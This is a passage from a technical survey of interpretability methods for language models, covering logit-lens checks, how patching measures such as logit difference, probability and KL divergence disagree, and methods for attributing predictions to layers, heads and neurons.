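*Darkness Visible* gives further evidence that late layers can make large, specific changes. It examined the last MLP in GPT-2 Small at 204,800 positions and grouped the positions by how many of seven neurons were firing. These neurons tend to be active when the next token is predictable. At the 206 positions where none fired, the MLP raised the next token's probability by an average of 18.7 points. At the 77,950 positions where all seven fired, it lowered the probability by an average of 2.0 points.

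Even in the second group, the MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. A rise in logit scale can't change the order of the tokens, so the MLP must have changed some logits relative to others. The 18.7-point gain is harder to interpret, since an ordinary write can greatly change a token's probability in the steep part of the curve.

The paper also claims that only the last layer has a small group of neurons that almost always fire together. On a scale from 0 to 1, it reports an overlap of 0.998 in the last layer and at most 0.384 in any other. But the automatic search that produced the figures for the other layers gives only 0.123 for the last layer, so it misses the group that the paper describes. It could have missed similar groups in the other layers.

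*The Hard Decision Layer* found a sudden change of rank in Qwen that is also hard to explain by steady gains alone, though the logits could have changed only slightly.

### A sequence of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and each one may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Confirm that the lens reproduces the model's actual output at the last layer. The first version of Rana's paper applied the final normalisation twice there. An error like this affects only the last point on the curve, so it can create or hide a last-layer jump.
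2. Plot the logit difference from a fixed competitor, and the gain in log-probability at each layer. If the difference rises at the same rate before and during the jump, there is no need to look for a special late layer. If the gains in log-probability grow during the jump, equal writes can't explain it.
3. Plot every token's logit at one layer against its logit at the layer before. A pure rise in scale puts all the tokens on a straight line with a slope greater than 1. A token that the layer specifically promotes lies above the line.
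4. Repeat the curves with a tuned lens. If the token becomes readable several layers earlier, the plain lens has probably dated the answer too late.
5. Calculate how much each late component adds to the logit difference, and compare this with prompts that have a different answer. A component that adds the same amount to "Paris" whatever the question is not choosing "Paris".
6. Intervene on the model, before the jump and at the layer where it happens.

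The intervention uses two prompts that differ only in the landmark, such as "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". It copies the residual vector at the last position from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, just before the jump, and lets the remaining layers run normally. The outcome measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

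If "Paris" is still more probable, the later layers are bringing in decisive information from other positions. If "Rome" becomes more probable, the copied vector already contained enough information to produce the new answer. That information could be the answer itself or facts from which the later layers computed it, so a switch alone doesn't rule out a late computation.

The next step is to replace the suspected layer's write with its average over many prompts during an ordinary run. If the logit difference grows steadily across layers, this should reduce it by about as much as the same replacement at a neighbouring layer. If the layer only raises the logit scale, all the differences should shrink but the order should stay the same. If the correct answer's logit falls much more than those of other tokens, this shows that the layer's write was specific and necessary. If "Rome" had already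 won in the copying test, the layer may have been translating or looking up an answer from information already there.

If copying the late layer's write from the Colosseum run changes the answer, that doesn't show that the layer computed something new. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a component's output already reflects what earlier components did in the run it came from. In their made-up example, an attention head passes on the word "Nobel" and a later neuron combines it with "Peace" to predict "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output restores the answer, even though the neuron needed the head to produce that output.

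Removing a write can also understate its importance, because later components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up about 70% of the lost logit contribution. The final layer has no later layers to compensate for it, but a layer a few steps earlier does. The effect of removing that earlier layer's write should therefore be measured both with the later layers running normally and with their writes held at their original values.

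## Choosing a measure for patching experiments

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, usually takes three runs. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, which differs in a way that changes the answer. The third run uses the corrupted prompt but copies in one component's activation from the clean run. If the clean prompt's answer returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary. Both tests need a measure of the output, and a component can look important by one measure and irrelevant by another.

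### Comparing the measures on one example

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines the effect of a patch as the difference in a chosen measure between the corrupted and patched runs. One of its tasks uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right ending.

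Suppose a model, given this corrupted prompt, puts 57% on "John", 3% on "Mary" and 0.4% on each of 100 other tokens. On the clean prompt, the two names swap probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is −2.94 in the corrupted run and +2.94 in the clean run. Log-probability, probability and rank all refer to "Mary". Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first.

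KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Here $q_j$ is the probability of token $j$ in the clean run and $p_j$ is its probability in the run under test. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, so a successful patch lowers it.

If a patch changes the logit of token $j$ by $d_j$, the many-logit formula gives the effect on four of the measures. $T$ is the threshold that $d_j$ must exceed for the probability of token $j$ to rise.

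| Measure | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | $d_{\text{Mary}} - d_{\text{John}}$ |
| Log-probability | $d_{\text{Mary}} - T$ |
| Probability | $p_{\text{Mary}}\,(e^{d_{\text{Mary}}-T} - 1)$ |
| Fall in KL divergence | $\sum_j q_j d_j - T$ |

Only the first row leaves out $T$, which depends on every token's starting probability. The next table shows five different patches applied to the corrupted run.

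| Patch | Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability (points) | Fall in KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "Mary" by 2 nats | +2.00 | +1.82 | +15.6 | +0.96 |
| Lowers "Mary" by 2 nats | −2.00 | −1.97 | −2.6 | −1.11 |
| Raises both names by 2 nats | 0 | +0.42 | +1.6 | −0.38 |
| Lowers "John" by 2 nats | +2.00 | +0.68 | +2.9 | +0.62 |
| Halves every logit | +1.47 | −0.23 | −0.6 | +0.13 |

"Mary" ranks second before and after all five patches, so rank and accuracy don't change. These measures also misattribute effects that several components share. For example, three components might each add one nat to the logit difference, with "Mary" ranking first only when all three are patched. Patching any one of them alone then appears to have no effect, but patching it after the other two appears to produce the whole effect.

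Probability is less sensitive to logit changes near 0% and 100%. The first two patches make equal and opposite logit changes, but one moves the probability of "Mary" by six times as many percentage points as the other because that probability started near zero. Log-probability stays sensitive near zero but flattens near 100%. It also rises whether a patch promotes the right answer or suppresses a rival, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these may be different mechanisms.

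KL divergence covers every token, so it can be used on tasks with no obvious wrong answer. It increases with any departure from the clean run, whether that helps or harms the right answer. It also responds to changes that have nothing to do with the task. For example, raising the logits of both names by the same amount doesn't affect the choice between them, but it increases the divergence. Close to the clean distribution, KL divergence is nearly flat, so small deviations barely change it.

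### Zhang and Nanda's experiments

The standard advice to prefer logit difference and avoid probability comes from Zhang and Nanda's paper and Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 guide. Zhang and Nanda wanted to know whether published findings depended on choices such as which measure to use. One that might was the hypothesis from Meng and colleagues (2022) that a model recalls a fact in its MLPs at the last token of the subject, such as the final token of "The Eiffel Tower".

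They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, which answered 49% of them correctly. They corrupted a prompt either by swapping its subject for a similar one or by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time, at every layer and token position. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

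| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token dominates when effects are measured by probability, but when they are measured by logit difference it is only slightly ahead with swapped subjects and is behind with noise. The shape of softmax probably explains much of the gap. For a token at 1%, a patch that raises its logit by 1 nat adds 1.7 percentage points and a patch that raises it by 4 nats adds 34.5, so a fourfold difference in logit change becomes a twentyfold difference in probability change. The experiment shows that the support for Meng and colleagues' hypothesis depends heavily on the measure, but it can't establish which ratio is right because there is no independent record of how much each position contributes.

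The name-completion experiment is a better test because *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already mapped the attention heads involved in the task. Two of these heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer), lower the logit of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda patched every head in GPT-2 small over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across heads.

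With swapped names, logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability missed head 11.10. The right answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The cutoff for detection was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. A drop from 3% to 0.8% is a fall of about 1.3 nats in log-odds, which would lower a probability of 50% by 29 percentage points.

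Zhang and Nanda confirmed the explanation by changing the right answer's baseline probability. Corrupting with noise left that probability at 0.13, and measuring probability then detected both heads. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones lowered it to 0.0005, and only logit difference still detected the heads. Probability can also hide effects when patching in the other direction. Corrupting a harmful head in a clean run should raise the right answer's probability, but if it is already 99%, it can rise by at most one percentage point.

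### The case for logit difference, and its weak points

Zhang and Nanda also give a reason to prefer the logit difference in principle. A model may contain a head that raises the logits of all names equally. This head helps the model predict a name but doesn't help it choose between "Mary" and "John", and subtracting one logit from the other removes the head's effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logit difference is the natural unit for transformers because the residual stream is a sum. In their example, a component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, which adds one nat in favour of the other name, "Mary", whatever the other components do. If its effect were measured in probability, the result would depend on which other patches were in place. They allow for exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the existing logit difference.

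They also raise two objections to their own preferred measure, the logit difference. One is that it can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell rather than because the right answer's logit rose. In the table of patches, raising the logit of "Mary" and lowering the logit of "John" both increase the difference by 2, but lowering "John" leaves "Mary" with a probability of only 5.9%.

The other, more serious objection is that the logit difference can improve when a patch only damages the model. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so indiscriminate damage lowers the wrong answer most. Researchers often normalise the logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. On that scale, the patch that halves every logit scores 0.25. A patch that wrecked the model completely and left all tokens equally likely would score 0.5, which a reader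 could mistake for restoring half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers. Here the damage shows up as a fall in the log-probability of "Mary". The KL divergence does not detect the damage from halving the logits, since it improves by 0.13. It would detect the complete wreck, because in this example a flat distribution is further from the clean run than the corrupted run is.

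They worry most about the choice of measure in exploratory work, where researchers patch one component at a time and want to give partial credit. In a confirmatory experiment, which tests whether a proposed set of components can do the whole task, they expect all the measures to agree, and accuracy may be what researchers care about.

### When probability is the right measure

Zhang and Nanda generally advise against using probability to search for components. But probability is a direct measure of what the model will output. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, a token's probability is how often it will appear. The logit difference between two names may reverse without any user noticing if both names' probabilities stay below 0.1%.

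Probability also handles tasks with many acceptable answers, because adding the probabilities of several tokens gives the total probability of an acceptable answer, which adding their logits does not. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit difference for tasks whose right and wrong answers are single tokens, and a difference in probabilities for its other tasks.

When the probability of the right answer is near 100%, the error rate is more useful to report. If two tokens hold all the probability, raising the right token's logit lead from 3 to 8 adds less than 5 percentage points to its probability, but cuts the error rate from 4.7% to 0.03%.

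### Circuit discovery since 2025

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is meant to account for some behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark for methods that find circuits. They adopt logit difference on the strength of Zhang and Nanda's evidence, while conceding that no measure is perfect. Their change is in what they do with it. They define the faithfulness of a circuit as

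$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. Heads that lower the right answer cause trouble here. A circuit that leaves them out can reach an $f$ of 1.2, outperforming the model it is supposed to explain.

Mueller and colleagues respond with two scores, both calculated over a range of circuit sizes. The first is the area under the curve of $f$, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises an $f$ of 1.2 as much as one of 0.8 and suits researchers who want to explain everything the model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) keeps both. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the second score can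 penalise a method for correctly finding harmful components, because including them in a circuit can lower $f$.

Logit difference remains common in newer work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses it to compare singular and plural verb forms and find circuits made of single neurons. Other papers adapt it to tasks with several wrong answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of nine alternative confidence levels and reports how often a patch changes the top token. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) makes a similar pairing for four-option questions, on the grounds that a component may support the right option by lowering the logits of the others.

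Answers of several tokens are harder to compare. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares only the first token of each answer, which fails if both answers begin with the same token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read numbers off bar charts, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer and subtracts one total from the other. This loses some of the simplicity of a logit difference, because the threshold $T$ cancels only while the two answers share the same preceding text. After they diverge, each log-probability can saturate separately.

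#### Gradients and KL divergence

Patching thousands of components one by one is slow, so many methods estimate the effects from the slope of the measure. The simplest of these methods doesn't work with KL divergence. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) explains that it takes the slope at the unpatched clean run, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the slope is also zero and every component would score zero. The paper solves this by averaging slopes taken at several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs.

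Log-probability has a milder form of the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes slopes of the right answer's log-probability. Each slope equals $1-p$ times the slope of the average logit difference between the answer and its rivals, where $p$ is the answer's probability and the average is weighted by the rivals' probabilities. Within one prompt, the factor $1-p$ does not change the ranking of components. But in an average over prompts, it gives a prompt answered at 50% 50 times the weight of one answered at 99%.

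*Demystifying Variance* reports that KL divergence became infinite for Pythia-160M because rounding turned tiny probabilities into exact zeros. Calculating the log-probabilities directly from the logits should avoid this.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces one prediction back through a model's internal features to the words of the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) ends its graphs at logits. For a given prompt, the method freezes the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps so that the direct effects on a logit add up exactly, which they would not do if the graph traced back from a probability.

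They use other measures for other tasks. When they prune a graph, they weight each output token by its probability, which removes features that mainly support unlikely tokens first. To check the influence scores, they ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence from the normal output. They judge their simplified stand-in for a model by how often its top token matches the original's. For their small research model, the largest stand-in they trained matched on 50% of the test prompts.

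*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a public implementation. By default, it traces the most likely tokens, stopping at ten or when they make up 95% of the probability, whichever comes first. It can also trace a logit difference.

A single logit needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives the example of GPT-2, whose raw logits can be around −100. A method that divides up that number mostly explains an arbitrary offset. The paper instead subtracts the mean logit of the whole vocabulary, or uses a logit difference where the task has a natural contrast. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) subtracts the mean unembedding vector, which is equivalent to subtracting the mean logit.

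Centring the logits removes an offset shared by all tokens, but a component that raises the logit of every city by 2 nats still raises the centred logit of "Paris" by almost 2 nats, because cities are a tiny part of the vocabulary. The measure therefore credits the component with promoting "Paris" even though it does not favour "Paris" over other cities. *ADAG* (2026) starts from the sum of the top few logits, which suits a search for everything behind a prediction. That sum would be a poor measure for studying why "Paris" scored higher than "London", since a component that raises "Paris" by one nat and lowers "London" by one nat leaves it unchanged.

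### How much the choice matters in practice

In some recent comparisons, the choice of measure made little difference. *Demystifying Variance* repeated experiments with KL divergence and reached no qualitatively different conclusions. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure based on an internal vector and found that both highlighted nearly the same heads and neurons. Such agreement shows that a result is robust to the choice of measure, but both measures can be wrong in the same way. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors with brackets, does not follow the advice and still scores individual patches by changes in probability.

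Other settings can matter as much as the measure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that a circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In their name task, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three heads that copy the right name when they corrupted the second mention of the subject. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every technique found all three heads.

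### Choosing a measure and reading disagreements

The measure should follow from the question, with a second one to catch its typical failure.

| Question | Measure | Check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Which components favour one answer over another? | Logit difference | Log-probability of each answer |
| Which components favour an answer over everything else? | Log-probability | Logit difference from the main competitor |
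| How often will the model produce this word? | Probability | The starting probability |
| Does the model get the question right? | Accuracy | Logit difference, for near misses |
| Does a circuit reproduce the model's full output? | KL divergence | Logit difference on the task |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many measures for every patch, since this costs little compared with running the model. If the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most. That is a sensible default for finding components, but the pattern of disagreement is often informative in itself:

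- If the logit difference rises and the right answer's log-probability doesn't, the wrong answer got worse. To test for general damage, patch in an activation from an unrelated prompt, a kind of control that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends. If the logit difference rises just as much, the original patch is not evidence of a specific mechanism.
- If probability rises and the logit difference doesn't, both answers gained from the other tokens. The component may help the model decide that a name comes next, without helping it decide which.
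- If only the KL divergence changes, the patch affects tokens outside the chosen pair. Listing the tokens whose probabilities changed most will show whether they matter.
- If accuracy changes a lot and the logit difference only a little, many prompts were close to a tie, and the component may be one of many small contributors.
- If probability and logit difference rank the components differently, convert the probabilities to log-odds. If the two rankings then agree, the disagreement came from the softmax curve. If they still differ, the components are probably affecting other tokens by different amounts.

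## Dividing a prediction among layers, heads and neurons

A patching experiment measures one component's effect on an output. Dividing the output among all the components is harder, because the shares should add up to the whole. Logits are easy to divide because each component's write adds the same amount to a logit whatever the others add. Probabilities are harder to divide because the effect of each write depends on the others.

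Suppose a token starts at 1% and two components each add 2 nats to its logit, while all other logits stay the same. Either component alone raises the probability by 5.9 percentage points. Together they raise it by 34.5 points, so whichever is added second gets credit for 28.6 of those points. When both are present, removing either one lowers the probability by 28.6 points, so the two removal effects add up to about 57 points, more than the total gain of 34.5.

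Averaging over both orders gives each write 17.3 points. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, which *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) applies to neurons and *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) applies to attention heads. With $m$ components there are $m!$ possible orders. In each order, a component gets credit for the change it makes when added to the components before it, and its Shapley value is the average of these credits. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* states that the values add up to the total and that a neuron that never improves the result gets zero.

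The division is harder when the writes are unequal. If one component adds 3 nats and then another adds 1, the first gets 15.9 percentage points and the second gets 18.7, although its write is a third of the size. The Shapley values are 24.4 and 10.2. Integrated Gradients, which increases both writes from zero together in tiny steps and sums the effects of each, gives 25.9 and 8.6. Both methods give the same total, apart from rounding, and softmax gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

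Shapley values also take a lot of computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete account of $n$ components requires $2^n$ runs of the model. The 96 writes in the largest GPT-2 would require more than $10^{28}$ runs. Sampling random orders reduces the number of runs, but many of those orders describe situations that never occur, because a late component computes its write from the earlier ones.

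### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution avoids the problem by splitting a logit instead of a probability. Each component's share is the dot product of its write with the token's unembedding vector, divided by the divisor the final normalisation actually used. In the four-token model, the logit difference between "Paris" and "the" splits into −3 from the embedding, 1 from layer 1 and 3 from layer 2, regardless of the order of the writes.

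The method treats the divisor as fixed, but removing a component would change it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error. For a final residual vector $r$ and a component's write $c$, they compared the attributed share with the true direct effect:

$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(r)\,W_U - \text{LN}(r-c)\,W_U$$

They did this for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences, using the logit of the correct next token. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to work with constant divisors, which brought the error to zero and made the model's predictions only slightly worse.

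Part of the 49% error may not matter. GPT-2's raw logits are near −100, so a 1% change in the divisor can shift all of them by about one nat without changing the probabilities. Repeating the comparison with logit differences would show how much of the error does affect the probabilities.

Large shares can also cancel each other. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently erase what earlier heads wrote. If one head adds 3 nats to a token's logit and a later head removes them, direct logit attribution gives the two heads large, opposite contributions. Someone who looked only at the first head would credit it with promoting the token, even though its effect did not last.

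Finally, the method counts only direct effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes these from the total effect of removing a component, which includes the resulting changes in later layers.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, try to recover the indirect part with one forward and one backward pass, instead of a separate run for each component. They start from the target token's unembedding vector and pass it backwards through the layers, replacing the non-linear steps in each attention layer and MLP with linear approximations. This gives an adjusted target vector at each depth, and a component's score is the dot product of its output with that vector. The scores are still in logits, and they no longer add up exactly because the softmax inside attention is approximated.

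### The increase in log-probability

Yu and Ananiadou wanted a score for single neurons that took account of the vector to which the model adds them, and that was roughly additive. They chose

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \ln p(w \mid x+v) - \ln p(w \mid x)$$

where $w$ is the correct token, $v$ is the neuron's write and $x$ is the residual vector just before it. By the many-logit formula, this equals the token's boost minus the threshold $T$. Unlike a share of one logit, it therefore counts what the neuron does to competitors.

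They compared it with seven other scores. For each question in a set with known one-word answers, they chose the ten feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, set them to zero and ran the model again. Llama-7B has about 352,000 such neurons and GPT2-large about 184,000. The table gives the correct token's average probability. "Coefficient" is how strongly the neuron fires, and "rank" is the correct token's place when the unembedding is applied to the neuron's vector alone.

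| Score used to choose the neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log-probability from the neuron alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Coefficient divided by rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 divided by rank | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the neuron's vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Coefficient times length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
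| Coefficient | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The largest gap is between scores that depend on the correct token and scores that don't. Removing the neurons that fired most strongly slightly raised the correct token's probability, presumably because many of them supported other words. The differences among the top three scores are small. Log-probability increase also came first on the other two measures, mean log-probability and mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the token's rank).

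The probability score chose neurons only in layers 23 to 31 of Llama-7B, while the other two scores chose neurons from layers 17 to 31. Adding half a nat to a token's logit raises a token at 0.1% to 0.16% and a token at 20% to 29%. The second increase is about 140 times as large as the first in probability, but in log-probability the first is 0.50 and the second is 0.38. The straight-line experiment, which had no layers, produced the same late bias.

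#### How well the scores add up

The scores of whole attention layers and MLPs add up exactly, because each score is measured from where the previous one ended. The scores of individual neurons don't add up to their layer's score, because the method adds each neuron separately to the same starting vector. On questions about capital cities, the MLPs of Llama-7B scored a total of 4.3 nats as whole layers, but the scores of their individual neurons summed to 5.1 nats.

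That total also reflects a lot of cancellation. The neurons with positive scores added up to 77.6, so the rest must have come to about −72.5. Yu and Ananiadou note that the combined score of the top 100 neurons, 6.3 in this case, is close to that of all neurons together, but these 100 account for only 8% of the positive total. Even so, removing the top 100 feed-forward neurons and the top 200 attention neurons for each question cut the correct token's probability by about 99% in both models, while removing 300 random neurons hardly changed it.

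The score misses neurons that affect the prediction by activating other neurons. Yu and Ananiadou call these query neurons, and look for them by measuring how closely a neuron's output matches the input pattern that activates a high-scoring neuron. Removing 1,000 query neurons from the shallower layers reduced the correct token's probability by about 95% in both models. Any method that measures only direct effects would give many of these neurons low scores.

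#### What has followed

These 2023 experiments included no comparison with gradient or patching methods, which Yu and Ananiadou list as a limitation. *ACE* (2025) uses the score to choose neurons for editing a model's knowledge, and *Back Attention* (2025) uses it to find important neurons in deep layers.

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) used log-probability increase as a baseline in a search for neurons related to hate speech. For each score, they removed ten neurons from GPT2-large and tested the model on ten sentences. Among the older scores, log-probability increase reduced the last word's mean log-probability the most, to −10.9, but the mean probability was still 10%, compared with 0.7% for neurons chosen by coefficient. This is probably because the last word's probability stayed near 100% in one sentence and fell almost to zero in the other nine, and with only ten sentences,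 one exception can decide the ranking.

Their own method gave a mean log-probability of −12.2. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give −10.8, so removing these neurons may have damaged the model's predictions in general, not just its handling of hate speech.

*Matryoshka attribution* gives up on shares and learns an order of importance. It works as follows:

1. Give every component a score of zero.
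2. Pick a random budget $k$ and convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$.
3. Run the model, blending each component's output with its output on a contrasting prompt. The lower the weight, the more of the contrasting output goes in.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference in favour of the original answer, then repeat with a new budget.

The budget keeps changing, so the scores have to work for both small and large sets of components. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a component with a score of 4 is not necessarily twice as important as one with a score of 2.

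The method leads the *MIB* circuit benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Each score is the area under a curve of normalised logit differences. These differences have no upper limit, and Arora and colleagues point out that very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. They therefore add a second measure, based on how often the model ranks the right answer above the wrong one, which gives more weight to small circuits.

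### IG-Lens

IG-Lens divides the probability itself among layers. Nguyen starts from a practical question, which is between which two layers the model produces a token's probability. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model and save the residual vectors at the position that predicts the token.
2. Choose some layers, always including the last one.
3. Take the average residual vector over all positions in the text as a baseline.
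4. Draw straight lines from the baseline to the first chosen layer's vector, from there to the second, and so on.
5. Apply Integrated Gradients along each line, and credit the result to the layer where the line ends.

If $f(h)$ is the token's probability after the final normalisation, unembedding and softmax, the share of the $j$th chosen layer is

$$\text{IG}_j = \int_0^1 \nabla f(h_{j-1} + a\,\delta_j)\cdot\delta_j\,da, \qquad \delta_j = h_j - h_{j-1}$$

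The layers' shares add up to the final probability minus the baseline probability. Integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends, so $\text{IG}_j = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1})$. The sum over layers includes every intermediate value once with a plus and once with a minus, so these values cancel.

But $f(h_j)$ is the logit-lens probability at layer $j$. The first chosen layer's share is therefore its logit-lens probability minus the value of $f$ at the baseline, and each later share is that layer's probability minus the previous chosen layer's. The integral, the gradients and the straight lines are unnecessary. Nguyen's default version skips the gradients and adds up small changes in $f$ along each line. It gives the same result with 4 steps as with 64, and would also do so with one.

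IG-Lens therefore has the same problems as a curve of logit-lens probabilities. If the plain lens cannot decode an answer in the early layers, the layer that converts it to a readable form gets the credit. If the token's probability reaches the steep part of the S-curve late, the late layers get most of the credit even when every layer adds the same amount to the logit. In the 50,000-token toy model, where eight layers each add 2 nats, layer 7 receives about 45 percentage points and layer 1 receives 0.002.

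#### The Hanoi example

Nguyen applies the method to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, as it answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The tokeniser splits the city's name into "H" and "anoi". For "H", layer 15 gets 70 points and layer 16 gets nearly all the rest. The shares for "anoi" are more spread out. The last column below is calculated from these shares.

| Layer | Share (points) | Probability so far | Rise in log-odds (nats) |
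|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.5 | 2.5% | – |
| 13 | 1.5 | 4.0% | 0.5 |
| 14 | 18 | 22% | 1.9 |
| 15 | 19 | 41% | 0.9 |
| 16 | 59 | almost 100% | about 8 or more |

Measured by probability, layers 14 and 15 get nearly the same credit, though layer 14 raised the log-odds twice as much. The last layer gets about three times as much credit as either, but it raised the log-odds at least four times as much as layer 14. Probability understates the last layer's contribution here because the token's probability ends up close to 1, where further increases in log-odds barely change it.

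In the same answer, the word "capital" gets 96 of its 100 points at layer 12, the earliest layer in the table. That share includes every change since the previous chosen layer or the baseline, so layer 12 didn't necessarily produce the word. Layer 14 gets −8 points, so the lens probability fell there before recovering.

#### Limits and an untested prediction

Nguyen acknowledges that the shares depend on which layers one chooses, and that they leave out what a layer contributes through the attention layers and MLPs above it. Nguyen argues that a method can't measure a layer's total effect, including these indirect contributions, and also have its shares add up to the change in probability, so IG-Lens only ensures that the shares add up.

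The paper also defines an onset layer, the earliest layer by which a fixed fraction of the probability has appeared. Nguyen calls the current rule preliminary because it treats decreases in probability the same as increases. The numerical checks confirm only that the shares add up. Nguyen proposes testing whether onset is meaningful by removing or patching the onset layer, which should lower the token's probability more than doing the same at other layers. The paper does not include this test.

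The toy model suggests that it could fail. Removing any one of the eight layers lowers the final logit by 2 nats and the probability from 96% to 76%, whether that layer's share was 45 points or 0.002 points. Real layers write unequal amounts and respond to one another, so the result could be different, but a large share is no reason to expect removing a layer to have a large effect.

### TPA: splitting a block among its heads

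Nguyen knew of no exact division of probability among layers before IG-Lens, but Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had already proved the same identity for individual attention layers and MLPs in *TPA*. They wanted to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents that a search system supplies. To measure how much of each token's probability came from the documents, they divided each attention layer's share among its heads.

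Because the heads' separate changes in probability don't add up to the layer's, Lu and colleagues go through logits:

1. Measure how much the attention layer changes the token's lens probability, $\Delta P_{\text{att}}$.
2. Calculate each head's direct contribution $\Delta z_h$ to the token's logit.
3. Apply softmax to these contributions and use the results to split the change in probability:

$$\Delta P_h = \Delta P_{\text{att}}\,\frac{e^{\Delta z_h}}{\sum_j e^{\Delta z_j}}$$

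4. Divide each head's share among the words it attends to, in proportion to its attention weights.

The head shares add up exactly to the layer's total, but they can be hard to interpret. Suppose an attention layer raises a token's probability by 10 percentage points, and its three heads contribute 2, 0 and −2 nats to the token's logit. The formula gives them 8.7, 1.2 and 0.2 points, so the third head gets positive credit even though it lowered the logit. In a layer with 32 heads, if one adds 2 nats and the other 31 add nothing, those 31 together receive 81% of the credit.

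When the layer lowers the token's probability, every head gets a negative share, because the weights are always positive. The head that raised the token's logit most gets the largest negative share.

Lu and colleagues justify the split with a small-change approximation, in which each head's effect on the probability is $p(1-p)\,\Delta z_h$ plus an error term. The error term contains the head's effect on all the other tokens' logits. It can be as large as the term they keep, since a head that raises every logit equally does not change the probability. The approximation would also suggest shares proportional to $\Delta z_h$, but they use its exponential because proportional shares become unstable when the heads' contributions nearly cancel.

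The final normalisation also has its own share, because the TPA lens leaves it out of the earlier readings. If it doubled all the logits in the four-token model, the probability of "Paris" would rise from 46% to 64%, and the normalisation's share would be 19 points even though this step favours no particular token.

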